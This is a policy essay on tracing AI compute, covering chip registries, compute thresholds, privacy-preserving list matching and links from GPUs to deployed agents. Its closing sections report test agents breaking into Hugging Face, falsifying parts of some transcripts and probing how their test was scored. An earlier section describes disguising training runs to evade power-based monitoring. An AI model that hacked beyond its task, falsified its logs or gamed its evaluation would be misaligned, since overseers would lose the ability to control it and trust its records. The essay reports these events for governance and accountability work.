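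*OHGOOD* requires the buyer to confirm a sale because a seller could otherwise keep a chip and report that someone else has it. Confirmation does not help if the buyer is a shell company working with the seller, so the non-profit would also verify identities, ask who really owns each company and inspect chips at random.

The non-profit might also collect a deposit of perhaps 5% of a chip's price and return it to the current owner over five years. For a $40,000 chip, that is $400 a year. A smuggler would willingly give that up, but the non-profit would see the unclaimed payment and know that the chip might be missing.

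### Who keeps the list and who checks it

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an influential early scheme for governments to check AI companies and for countries to check one another. AI chips would regularly save a compact record of the model they were training. Inspectors would pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, and compare the saved records with what the developer had declared. To pick at random, they would need a directory of chip owners that tracks each chip from the factory through any resale or damage.

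Random inspection of chips depends on a nearly complete registry. If a developer used 10,000 of a million registered chips (1%) for a banned training run, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But if the developer had kept those 10,000 chips out of the registry, no sample drawn from it, however large, would include them.

MIRI's draft treaty starts with the chips that owners already have. States would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, move it to a declared site if necessary, and register it. They would then send an updated register at least every 90 days, listing the location, type and quantity of the chips, how they are connected, and serial numbers or other identifiers "where available". A neocloud's server with eight H200s would fall below the limit on its own. Two such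 servers in one building would exceed it because they have about 2,260 gigabytes of GPU memory, compared with 1,280 for 16 H100s.

The technical body would check entries through site visits and shipping records. Its governing council, initially only the United States and China, could approve inspections at short notice, and both countries would also use their own intelligence services. These checks would work best on large sites. The treaty's drafters think clusters of more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find those of around 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be difficult to find.

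The treaty would not register individual chips outside these clusters. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V*, which annotates a parallel version of the draft, explains that few powerful chips should remain unaccounted for once states have listed their clusters, and that whistleblowers could help reveal new ones. That may be optimistic, since smugglers already move some GPUs in very small shipments.

Treaties usually leave each state to keep its own list of the items they cover. *OHGOOD* points out that under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, each state maintains a register of its nuclear material and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audits it. States might track AI chips the same way. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) predicts that the United States and China will begin by tracking chips within their own borders and sharing limited information, long before they agree to a treaty.

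### Proof of Cloud

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of companies, already runs a very small registry for a different purpose. It lists processors that its members have confirmed are in professional data centres. Customers of confidential computing want to know this because someone with physical access to a server can attack its protections, as TEE.fail demonstrated.

Members add a machine through what they call a ceremony, in which they send it random challenges, check its signed replies and compare results. *Proof of Cloud*, by the member company iExec, explains that several members must approve each entry before the processor's identifier goes into a permanent public registry. A customer can then look up the identifier from a machine's attestation report.

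The Proof of Cloud Alliance maintains a database of processors and publishes the code for its website and checking tools on GitHub, but its page there does not list the current number of machines. The alliance's first ceremony covered five machines at the European hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb, and a sixth was due within weeks, according to zkVerify (2025), a member of the alliance. The database could not serve as a GPU registry without a reliable record of which GPUs are connected to each processor.

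An operator can also move a machine after it has been registered. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, use "proof of cloud" as a general term for evidence that a machine belongs to a known data centre operator. They warn that a dishonest operator could remove an approved machine, which would continue to pass checks until its approval expired or somebody updated the inventory. Phala, a company that sells confidential cloud services, advertises that anyone can use Proof of Cloud to detect and revoke relocated hardware "immediately". But somebody would first have to notice the move, because a registry entry does not change when the server is moved.

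### From chip-hours to training compute

A registry lists hardware, while thresholds such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations apply to the total compute used to train a model. To calculate that total, a regulator multiplies the chip-hours used in training by the useful operations a chip performs per hour.

An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in AI training. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data or for one another, so a realistic speed is about 40% of the maximum, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The calculation is then:

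4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour

10²⁵ operations ÷ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 7 million chip-hours

A developer with 10,000 H100s would need about 29 days.

The figure of 7 million chip-hours is an estimate. The developer would need about 9.4 million at 30% of the chips' maximum speed and about 5.6 million at 50%. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the H100's maximum speed and could halve the chip-hours needed. Because the provider may not know which number format its customer uses, a regulator who wants to catch every large run should start asking questions well below 7 million chip-hours.

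Adding up chip-hours from different chip models also requires converting them to a common unit. The draft treaty does this with total processing performance, the measure in US export rules. The A100 has about 32% of the total processing performance of its successor, the H100, so 1,000 A100-hours count as about 320 H100-hours. This conversion is possible only if the registry records each chip's specific model, not just "GPU".

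### Counting the same chips once

Suppose a neocloud leases 100 eight-GPU servers to a broker for 30 days and reports 576,000 chip-hours (800 GPUs × 24 hours × 30 days). The broker rents the GPUs out for 80% of that time and reports 460,800 chip-hours. A regulator who adds the two reports gets 1,036,800 chip-hours, although the 800 GPUs could not have provided more than 576,000.

If both companies log GPU UUIDs with start and end times, the regulator can find the chip-hours that appear in both logs and subtract them once:

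576,000 + 460,800 − 460,800 = 576,000

The regulator can then assign each chip-hour to the last customer in the chain. The broker's customers had 460,800 chip-hours, and the GPUs were idle for the other 115,200.

Without identifiers, the broker could declare that it had leased all its GPUs from the neocloud, and the regulator could subtract them on that basis. This is less reliable if the broker also owns GPUs or leases from several suppliers, because it could then claim that its own chips were leased and so remove their use from the total. With UUIDs, the regulator would find that the broker's own chips were not in any supplier's log.

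The method requires both companies to report whole GPUs, because slice UUIDs in the broker's log would not match anything in the neocloud's.

### One customer at three providers

Chip identifiers are much less useful against a customer that spreads its work across providers. Suppose a developer uses three subsidiaries to rent 2.4 million chip-hours from each of three providers. Each provider sees about 35% of the chip-hours needed to reach a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so a warning set at half the threshold would never go off, even though the total of 7.2 million chip-hours is just over the threshold.

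If the providers compared their GPU UUIDs, they would correctly find no matches, because the developer used different chips at each one. The providers' records lack a shared identifier for the customer.

A possible model for counting compute across providers is the legal entity identifier, which financial regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis. This 20-character code identifies a company in any country, and its public database can also record the company's parent. If every provider had to obtain the code from large customers and report those customers' chip-hours to one office, the office could add up the use of each corporate group. A developer could still rent chips through a company with no declared connection to it, so the accuracy of the total would depend on how well providers check their customers.

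Even an accurate total would not show that the developer had crossed the threshold, because the threshold applies to each model separately and the 7.2 million chip-hours could have gone into one model or three smaller ones. Providers can try to recognise training from power and network use, but Ansari notes that this becomes less accurate when a developer splits a training run across several providers. The regulator would have to ask the developer what the runs were for.

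### Fleet size and the danger of a central list

A complete registry would reveal how many chips each company has, where they are and when it bought more. A competitor could use this to estimate how large a model the company can train. The same information about an army or an intelligence agency could be a military secret.

*OHGOOD* nevertheless recommends making the whole register public by default, though it also suggests limiting access to governments or approved organisations as alternatives. It gives two precedents: the IAEA publishes the locations of nuclear reactors, and public lists of internet addresses include military ones. But a reactor is hard to hide and stays in one place for decades, while the number of chips at a site can change in a week and reveal the site owner's plans.

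Confidential exchange between governments has a stronger precedent. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the locations and site diagrams of their strategic weapons under a classified agreement. The draft treaty cites this exchange as a model. The comparison is imperfect because the two governments owned the weapons, whereas private companies own most AI chips and might not trust either government with their data.

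A central list is also attractive to thieves, hackers and hostile states. MIRI's draft treaty adds to this concern because it would concentrate chips at declared sites, partly so that other countries could disable them if a government broke the agreement. As a last resort, the treaty would permit military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. A state that feared such an attack would have good reason to leave sites off its register.

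The largest data centres can be identified by their size and power use, so an enemy would learn little from a list of their addresses. The registry would reveal more about small sites. To limit the damage from a leak, each provider could keep its own list and answer questions about individual devices. Google already does something similar for processors, according to Flashbots. Anyone with a processor's identifier from an attestation report can look it up in Google's public host registry to check whether the machine belongs to Google.

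### Hashed and privately matched lists

If each company published a hash of every serial number, matching hashes would indicate the same board, but the hashes would not keep the lists secret. Although a hash function can't be run backwards, anyone could hash all the possible serial numbers and look for matches.

Many Nvidia boards have 13-digit serials, which allow at most 10 trillion values. A fast graphics card can calculate more than 10 billion common hashes per second, so it could hash every possible serial in under 17 minutes. At that speed, one card would take about 58 years to try every 64-bit PDI, but 1,000 cards would take only three weeks. A UUID with effectively random digits would have too many possible values to try. If Nvidia calculates the UUID from the PDI, however, someone who knew the formula would only have to try the possible PDIs.

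Customer A, as a former tenant, could hash the eight UUIDs it saved and check whether the neocloud's GPUs were on the list, without guessing any identifiers. Mixing a secret key into the hashes would keep outsiders from doing this, but every company that needs the key to compare lists could still test its own guesses.

Private set intersection solves much of this problem. In a common version, two companies hash their identifiers into numbers. Each company raises its numbers to a secret power, sends the results to the other, and raises the numbers it receives to its own secret power. The result is the same whichever company's power is applied first, so an identifier on both lists produces the same final number. Neither company can test guesses about the other's identifiers on its own, because it does not have the other's secret.

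The companies still learn the length of each other's lists, which reveals fleet size unless they add dummy entries. A dishonest company could also put guessed identifiers on its own list to see which ones match. Requiring a signature from each chip's device identity key would prevent this, at least for chips that support attestation.

Private matching may be even more useful for identifying shared customers than for identifying chips. Hashing a legal entity identifier hides almost nothing, because the codes are public and there are only a few million of them. Some matching methods can also add up numbers attached to the matching entries, and Google released software for a two-party version in 2019. A three-party version could reveal that one corporate group had used 7.2 million chip-hours without showing any provider the others' customer lists.

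Hashing works better for proving that nobody has altered a list. Naci Cankaya writes in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made* that TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, has a record of the identifiers it puts into them. Cankaya wants TSMC to publish a cryptographic commitment to this record, which could be a single hash of the whole list combined with a long random number, so that guessing the list from the hash is impractical. If police later seized a chip, TSMC could reveal its record and show that it had not changed since the commitment. This would cost almost nothing, but it would not expose a chip that TSMC had left out of the record.

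### The Pentium III serial number

An earlier hardware identifier failed because people feared it would be used to track them. In January 1999 Intel announced that its Pentium III processor would have a 96-bit serial number that software could read. Intel promoted the number as a way to make online shopping more secure and help companies manage their computers. Privacy groups called for a boycott because websites could use it to recognise the same computer, and therefore its owner, across the web.

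Intel responded within days by promising software that would turn the number off by default. The German computer magazine *c't* then reported that a program could turn it back on without the owner's knowledge. Intel left the feature out of the Pentium 4 in 2000. The security expert Bruce Schneier had also criticised the number as poor security because a website would have to trust the customer's software to report the true number, and the GPU UUID has the same weakness.

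Intel's server processors have an inventory number. These machines mostly belong to companies, so the number reveals little about any person. A registry of data-centre GPUs would raise similarly few privacy concerns, but one that included gaming cards would link millions of named people to their computers. *OHGOOD* therefore proposes to stop tracking chips sold to low-risk buyers and keep only a record such as the shop's order number.

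Intel has since introduced an identity that an owner can reset. In the scheme that Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe, a server generates this identity at installation, and the cloud provider signs a statement that the server belongs to its fleet. If the owner resets the identity before selling the server, nobody can use it to trace the server to its next owner. Export investigators want to trace servers between owners, so a registry for export control would also need a permanent identifier.

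### Phone registers

Mobile phones have the closest thing to a worldwide hardware registry. Every phone has a 15-digit number called an IMEI, which it sends when it connects to a network. Operators can add a stolen phone's IMEI to a shared list, and networks that use the list will block it.

The system has had mixed results. India's government reported in late 2025 that its national register had helped people recover more than 700,000 lost or stolen phones. But thieves can change the IMEI on some phones, which led Britain to outlaw the practice in 2002. Manufacturers and repair shops can also create duplicate IMEIs. In 2020 police in the Indian city of Meerut found more than 13,500 phones with the same IMEI.

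Blocking also works only in countries that take part. In 2025 London police broke up a gang suspected of sending up to 40,000 stolen phones to China, where many networks do not check the international list. Apple's activation lock, introduced in 2013, does not depend on the network, because the phone itself requires the owner's password. Reported iPhone thefts fell by about 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York over the following year, though other causes may have contributed.

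Smuggled GPUs would be harder to detect with a registry than stolen phones are. A stolen phone has to connect to a network to be of much use, so operators can check its IMEI. A smuggled H200 can train a model in a closed data centre without ever reporting its UUID to anyone outside. It would be detected only if someone else, such as a customs officer, a repair centre or a cloud customer, checked its identifier against the registry.

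## From the chip to the AI deployment that ran on it

Police can use a registry to trace a seized GPU to its owner, and may be able to use the owner's placement records to trace it to a customer. To learn what the customer's AI system was doing, they need records from inside the rented instance, most of which belong to the customer.

The chain above the hardware runs from a chip at a certain time to a job, a container, a set of model weights, a deployment, an agent instance and finally an action. The weights are the numbers a model has learned in training. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent instance as one running copy of an agent, which works for a particular user and has its own history, tools and memory. An agent instance is different from the instances that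 cloud providers rent out.

### From GPU 3 to customer B's model

The UUID on the suspect's laptop belongs to GPU 3 in server N17. It leads the police to instance 622 and customer B if the spreadsheet's times are in UTC. If B runs Kubernetes on the instance and monitors its GPUs with Nvidia's DCGM exporter, the pod name in the exporter's measurements identifies the job.

Kubernetes also records a digest of the container's image, the package of program files the container started from. The digest is a hash, so the police can check whether B used a well-known public package. But that package is probably a general-purpose model server, a program that can load thousands of different models. Weights are usually too large to put in the image, so the program downloads them when it starts. One container could be running a maths tutor while another with the same digest runs a model trained to write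 scam emails.

The program's start-up log normally gives the model's name or the folder it was loaded from, but B can choose both. A hash of the weight files would be better evidence of which model ran, but B doesn't need one to run the model and may never have calculated one.

The same weights can also serve several deployments. B could give them one set of standing instructions for a customer-service chatbot and another for an agent that makes payments. To tell these apart, the police need B's settings files, including the version in use on 15 March. They then need a request log with a session number to find the agent instance, and a log of the agent's tool use to find the action.

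In the table, "recorded now" means common software already makes the record in ordinary use. "Possible" means the operator could make and keep it with existing tools. "Missing" means nobody normally makes it.

| From | To | Evidence | Who holds it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU 3 at 16:30 | Instance 622 | Inventory and placement record | Neocloud | Recorded now |
| Instance 622 | Job | GPU measurements with pod names | B | Recorded now, if B monitors its GPUs |
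| Job | Container | Image digest in Kubernetes | B | Recorded now, but not for long |
| Container | Weights | Hash of the weight files | B | Possible |
| Weights | Deployment | Dated settings files | B | Possible |
| Deployment | Agent instance | Request log with session numbers | B, or the company that runs the agent | Possible |
| Agent instance | Action | Log of tool use, matched with the outside service's log | Whoever runs the agent, and the outside service | Possible |
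| GPU 3 | One user's request | Log of which GPUs worked on which request | Nobody | Missing |

The neocloud holds only the evidence for the first step. If B has deleted the rest, the police will know who rented the GPU but not which model it ran. Attestation would not help them identify the model, because it does not reveal how anyone uses a machine's computing power, as Monfared and colleagues point out.

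### Why one GPU serves many users

A language model produces its reply one small piece of text at a time, and for each piece the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory. This takes almost as long for one user as for many, so model servers combine requests from different users into a batch and process them together. At 16:30, GPU 3 might have been working on replies to 200 people.

One reply also needs many GPUs. A model with 400 billion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 400 gigabytes, while an H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory. B could split every layer of the model across all eight GPUs, so that each does about an eighth of the arithmetic for every reply. All eight GPUs would then be serving all 200 users, and the police could not match a single GPU to a particular user or reply.

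Larger services can also spread one task's requests across many servers. Suppose B expands to ten servers, and a load balancer (a program that distributes incoming requests) picks one at random for each request. An agent that calls the model 50 times during a task would use 9.9 of the ten servers on average (10 × (1 − 0.9⁵⁰)). Real load balancers often try to keep a conversation on one server, because that server has already processed the earlier messages, but they move it when the server is busy or fails. Some services also split a single request, with one group of GPUs processing the question and another generating the answer.

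For this reason, Chan and colleagues describe an agent instance as an abstraction that may have no hardware of its own. Monfared and colleagues list partitioning among the features of shared GPUs that prevent outsiders from attributing compute use.

B could close much of the gap by logging the server ID for each request. At 200 bytes per entry, the log entries for ten million requests a day would take up only 2 gigabytes. Adding the GPU UUIDs would not narrow the search any further, because all eight GPUs work on every request.

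Training is easier to trace than inference because a training job normally has its GPUs to itself for days or weeks, so a list of UUIDs with start and end times can describe the whole run. Hardware identifiers are therefore better suited to compute thresholds, which concern training, than to investigations of what a finished model did.

### From a harmful action back to the server

Now suppose the police start with a fraudulent payment rather than a chip. An agent made the payment through a bank's website at 16:30 UTC on 15 March, and B runs the agent's software on instance 622, which also runs the model.

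| Step | Evidence | Who holds it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to network address | Web log | Bank | Recorded now |
| Address to cloud provider | Public registers of address blocks | Internet registries | Recorded now |
| Address to instance 622 | Log of address assignments | Neocloud | Recorded now for a fixed address; possible for a shared one |
| Instance 622 to server N17 | Placement record | Neocloud | Recorded now |
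| N17 to its eight GPUs | Inventory | Neocloud | Recorded now |
| Instance 622 to agent instance and user | Logs of requests and tool use | B | Possible |
| Agent instance to weights | Settings files and weight hash | B | Possible |
| Payment to GPU 3 alone | Log of which GPUs worked on which request | Nobody | Missing |

Many instances can share one public address. The provider's network equipment then distinguishes their connections by port number, a label on each connection. If the bank recorded the address but not the port, the neocloud might have to give the police a list of several hundred instances.

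The two hardware steps are the easiest in the table but contribute the least. Once the police have instance 622, they also have its account and B's name, and they can go to B for the remaining records. They would need the server ID if they wanted to copy N17's disks before the neocloud wiped them, or if they suspected the neocloud of protecting its customer.

The example is also unusually simple because the agent's software and the model run on the same machine. Often, a server with GPUs runs the model, while a separate, ordinary computer runs the agent's software, opens websites and sends the payment. The bank sees only the ordinary computer's address. If that computer is a user's laptop, the address leads to a home internet connection, and the police may never learn that N17 was involved.

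### When the request passes through an intermediary

Many people use a model through another company's product. For example, a travel company might run the agent on its own servers and send text to B's model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another over the internet. The bank's log would then contain the travel company's address.

The travel company can identify its user and knows that it pays B for a model. B's log shows a request from the travel company but probably not the user's name. The neocloud sees encrypted traffic in and out of instance 622. To trace the payment to N17, the police need records from the travel company, then B, then the neocloud, and any of these companies may be in another country.

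The forward search from GPU 3 stops sooner. The police can reach B and get a list of its customers, but B can't tell them which of the travel company's users made the payment, or even that there was a payment, because the agent sent it from somewhere else.

GPU UUIDs can link companies' records when they resell hardware, but not when one sells access through an API. The travel company never sees B's UUIDs, and even if it did, they would be the same for all 200 users. Both companies need to store the same request number for each request. Otherwise, they would have to match requests by time and length, which is unreliable on a busy service. Some model providers let an app attach a hashed user identifier to each request, which helps if the app uses it honestly.

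The travel company might also send each request to whichever model provider is cheapest at that moment. It would then need its own log to find out which provider's model had replied.

Agents can also be intermediaries for one another. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) says that agents increasingly create other agents and pass them instructions and credentials. The companies involved rarely verify these handovers cryptographically or decide in advance who is responsible for each one.

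### IDs for AI systems and agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as one user's chat session. The ID would contain a unique identifier and attributes such as the deployer's name, safety certificates, test results or a link to earlier incidents. The paper compares it to an aircraft's tail number, which an inspector can use to look up that aircraft's repairs.

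An AI instance's ID could also refer to the instance that created it. If somebody told an agent to run an influence campaign and it started a separate agent for each target, an investigator could follow the IDs back to the original agent.

A bank that receives such an ID needs to know that it is genuine. Chan and colleagues name three ways in which it might not be:

- An attacker alters the ID on its way to the bank. Ordinary internet encryption prevents this.
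- An attacker invents an ID and claims that a reputable deployer issued it. The deployer's digital signature prevents this.
- An attacker copies a genuine ID and uses it for a different agent. To prevent this, the deployer has to bind the ID to what the agent actually sends, as some existing standards do for the origin of photographs and other content.

The 2025 paper separates the ID from what it calls identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for it. Chan and colleagues compare this to a car's licence plate. The owner's name does not have to be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for legal action.

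Adding a GPU UUID to the ID's attributes would help very little. If a model runs on ten servers, the right UUIDs could change with each request. The bank could not look them up, because it has no access to the neocloud's inventory. A dishonest operator could copy in the UUIDs of someone else's GPUs. Listing the real UUIDs would also reveal how many servers an operator has and how it uses them.

A server ID could be useful in a few cases. If B turned out to be a shell company with no staff or records, the police could use a server ID and a time to go straight to the neocloud. A network address usually allows this too, but not when the agent's software runs somewhere else.

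Hardware evidence might matter more in what the 2024 paper calls decentralised deployment, in which users run AI systems on their own or rented machines. No AI company is then in a position to issue an ID, but the cloud provider could issue one by signing a statement that the instance belongs to a customer whose identity it has checked. The statement wouldn't need a GPU identifier, because the provider would be vouching for the instance and the customer, but the provider would need its placement records to find the machine later.

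None of this would stop a criminal from running an agent without an ID. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments and think services should still accept agents without IDs, perhaps with limits on how often they can make transactions. They leave chains of deployers, like the travel company and B, for later work.

### Credentials for programs on attested machines

A workload credential is a certificate that one program can use to prove its identity to another. Kurtz and Krawiecka recommend an open standard called SPIFFE for AI agents in companies. Its best-known implementation, SPIRE, works roughly as follows:

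1. A small program on each machine proves the machine's identity to a central server. It can use the TPM's key or the cloud provider's signed instance document.
2. When a workload asks for a credential, the small program checks some facts about it with the operating system or Kubernetes, such as its pod name and image digest.
3. If the facts match a rule that the operator has written, the workload receives a certificate with a name such as "payments-agent".
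4. The certificate expires after a short time, often an hour, and the workload has to get a new one.

A thief who copies a workload certificate and its private key can use them for an hour at most, whereas an API key is a fixed password that usually works from any machine until someone cancels it.

The certificate names the workload but normally includes no GPU UUID or server serial number. The central server's records link the workload to the hardware and can show that a machine with a certain TPM key hosted "payments-agent" at 16:30. If B keeps these records, it can use them to link the server to the job and the job to the container, with better evidence than a pod name in a monitoring file.

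B also writes the rules and chooses the names. An outsider who trusts B can rely on the certificate, but if B gives a harmful agent a harmless name, the certificate will not show it. The outsider needs evidence about the weights to learn which model the agent uses.

### Signed hashes of model weights

A developer can hash each of a model's weight files, put the hashes in a list and sign it. Anyone who downloads the files can hash them again and compare the results with the list. If the hashes match, the files are exactly the ones the developer released. Hashing a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes in total, takes only 70 seconds at 2 gigabytes per second.

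The hashes identify only exact copies. If B changes one parameter out of 70 billion, the hash of the file containing it will be completely different, though users would notice no change in the model. Routine changes, such as training the model a little further or storing its numbers in a smaller format, also alter the hash. A registry that lists dangerous models by hash would therefore miss any copy with a trivial edit.

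A matching file on B's disk also doesn't show that the GPU has loaded it. Confidential virtual machines offer a way to prove this. The processor keeps a measurement register that software can add to but cannot overwrite. When the model server loads the weights, it calculates their hash, *h*(*w*), and the processor updates the register:

*r*(new) = *h*(*r*(old) ‖ *h*(*w*))

The symbol ‖ means the processor joins the two values before hashing them. Since the new value depends on everything added earlier, B cannot remove an entry without restarting the machine. The processor then includes the register in its signed attestation report.

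An outsider checking the report also needs to examine the program that loaded the weights, because a program could be written to hash one model and run another. The report also contains a measurement of that program, which the outsider can check against the source code if B has published a version that others can rebuild exactly.

To link each reply to the machine that produced it, the virtual machine creates a signing key, puts the public half in its attestation report, and signs every reply with the private half. The travel company could then keep proof that a specific reply came from a machine running specific code and weights. If the virtual machine had also attested its GPUs, the proof would also show that they were certified chips.

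This is the closest existing technology comes to linking the whole chain, but it works only for operators who choose to set it up. An honest B could use it to show customers that it serves the model they pay for, but a criminal would run the model without it. It also depends on the processor's attestation keys, which attackers with physical access have extracted, and the H200s' owner has that access.

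### Identifying a workload from its power use

An auditor can still learn something without B's help from the electricity B's GPUs use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether an outsider could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and took 10 million measurements a second.

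The experiment used 17 open-weight models with between 4 billion and 21 billion parameters. Each model did inference and three kinds of training, and ten five-second recordings of each model on each task made 680 recordings. Another 250 recordings covered 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU. A classifier then labeled each of the 930 recordings as AI or non-AI and, if AI, as training or inference.

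The classifier was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen before. Training was easy to recognise because, unlike inference, it includes an optimizer update, the step that changes the model's weights. During this step the GPU spends most of its time moving data to and from memory, so its power use drops briefly.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, as a dishonest operator might, and made another 680 recordings. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It still caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the four.

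The fourth disguise mixed inference with a light form of training called LoRA, which changes only a small set of added weights. The classifier caught it 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looked for the drop in power raised this to at least 98%, though the researchers designed that rule with this disguise in mind.

The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary training of the whole model, so an operator would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours to process the same data.

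Rahman and Tajdari had earlier used the readings that Nvidia's own software takes once a second. Their method detected only 42.6% of the training in its hardest test, according to Gargiulo and Kulp. The operator's software also supplies the readings, so it could replay old ones from an innocent job. An auditor's own probe avoids this problem, but somebody has to install it on the operator's premises and make sure nobody tampers with it.

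The study used only one GPU, so the method's accuracy on other H200s is unknown. The researchers also chose settings that ensured every five-second training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update. A large training run can go more than five seconds between updates, so an auditor might have to record for longer. If 3% of recordings were misclassified in a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, a single round of checks would get about 300 GPUs wrong. That matters less for a training run on thousands of GPUs, because most of them would still be classified correctly.

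The police could use a probe on GPU 3 to tell that B was running a model rather than training one, but not which model it was or who was using it. The recording also contains no hardware identifier, so the auditor would have to note which GPU the cable supplied, and that GPU's UUID, when installing the probe.

### Tracing the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had to start from a harmful action and find the AI system behind it, as the police do in the bank example.

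Hugging Face had detailed evidence of what the agents did. A technical timeline from the company, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which the company reconstructed from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used. But in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face said it did not know which model was behind the attack, or even whether the attacker had used a company's hosted model or run an open-weight one.

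Network addresses were a poor guide to the source of the attack because the agents sent some of their traffic through other organisations' services. One was an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. An investigator who traced the application's address would have reached that customer, who had nothing to do with the attack.

The connection came from passwords and account names. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in one of its evaluations. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored on an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel those credentials.

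Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because the attacker had taken them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this was how OpenAI found out that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and an OpenAI host name, which belonged to a service for distributing software packages, not to a GPU server.

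The two companies made the connection about nine days after the agents first got data from Hugging Face's production systems, four days after the public disclosure and one day after OpenAI's alert. OpenAI mentions no GPU UUID, serial number or other hardware identifier in its account of the tracing. Outside investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour, but not how OpenAI traced them.

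A hardware identifier would probably not have made the search faster. The agents' commands ran on ordinary machines, so Hugging Face had no reason to expect a GPU UUID in its logs. If it had found one, it might have used a registry to trace the GPU to a data centre and then to OpenAI as the tenant. The credentials also led to OpenAI, and the files around them helped show which evaluation was involved.

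OpenAI could also have acted earlier on evidence it already had. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious network activity to the same type of evaluation, but the employees on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI now monitors the agents' written reasoning more widely and says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This claim is weaker evidence than a test on a new case, because OpenAI had already studied the breach when it made the claim.

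### Which agent did what

Finding the company did not show which agent took each action. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and roughly 700 joined the attack. The agents used two different models. Several agents could have the same task, so the task name did not identify an agent either.

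The agents also chose their own names. One called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, and a later agent with the same task chose a name that also began with PHASEONE. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. An assigned ID of the kind that Chan and colleagues propose would have prevented this confusion.

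Separate credentials for each workload would also have helped. Until early July, many of OpenAI's test workloads logged in to the package service with a shared credential, so the credential in a login record was not enough to tell one agent from another. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads after an earlier incident, about a week before the attack on Hugging Face.

Investigators then have to decide how far to trust the agents' own logs. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings may concern different copies of the logs. Either way, a company that wants to link an agent to its actions should keep a copy that the agent cannot reach.

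Hugging Face inferred from the action logs that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning in the transcripts, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring worked.

OpenAI also had to find every place where the models involved were still running. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of internal research models behind most of the attack. They later found another version from that family that was receiving little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. A current list of which weights were loaded on which servers might have revealed it sooner. Such a list requires server IDs as well as weight hashes, and compiling one would have been a more practical use of hardware identifiers in this case than tracing the attack.

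Only a company that controls a model can shut it down in this way. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) list the measures a developer can take after an incident, from blocking certain users to withdrawing the model completely. They note that these measures are largely unenforceable for open-weight models. If customer B's model caused the harm, its original developer could do nothing about the copy on N17. The neocloud could stop instance 622, but B could load the same weights on another provider's GPUs the same day.
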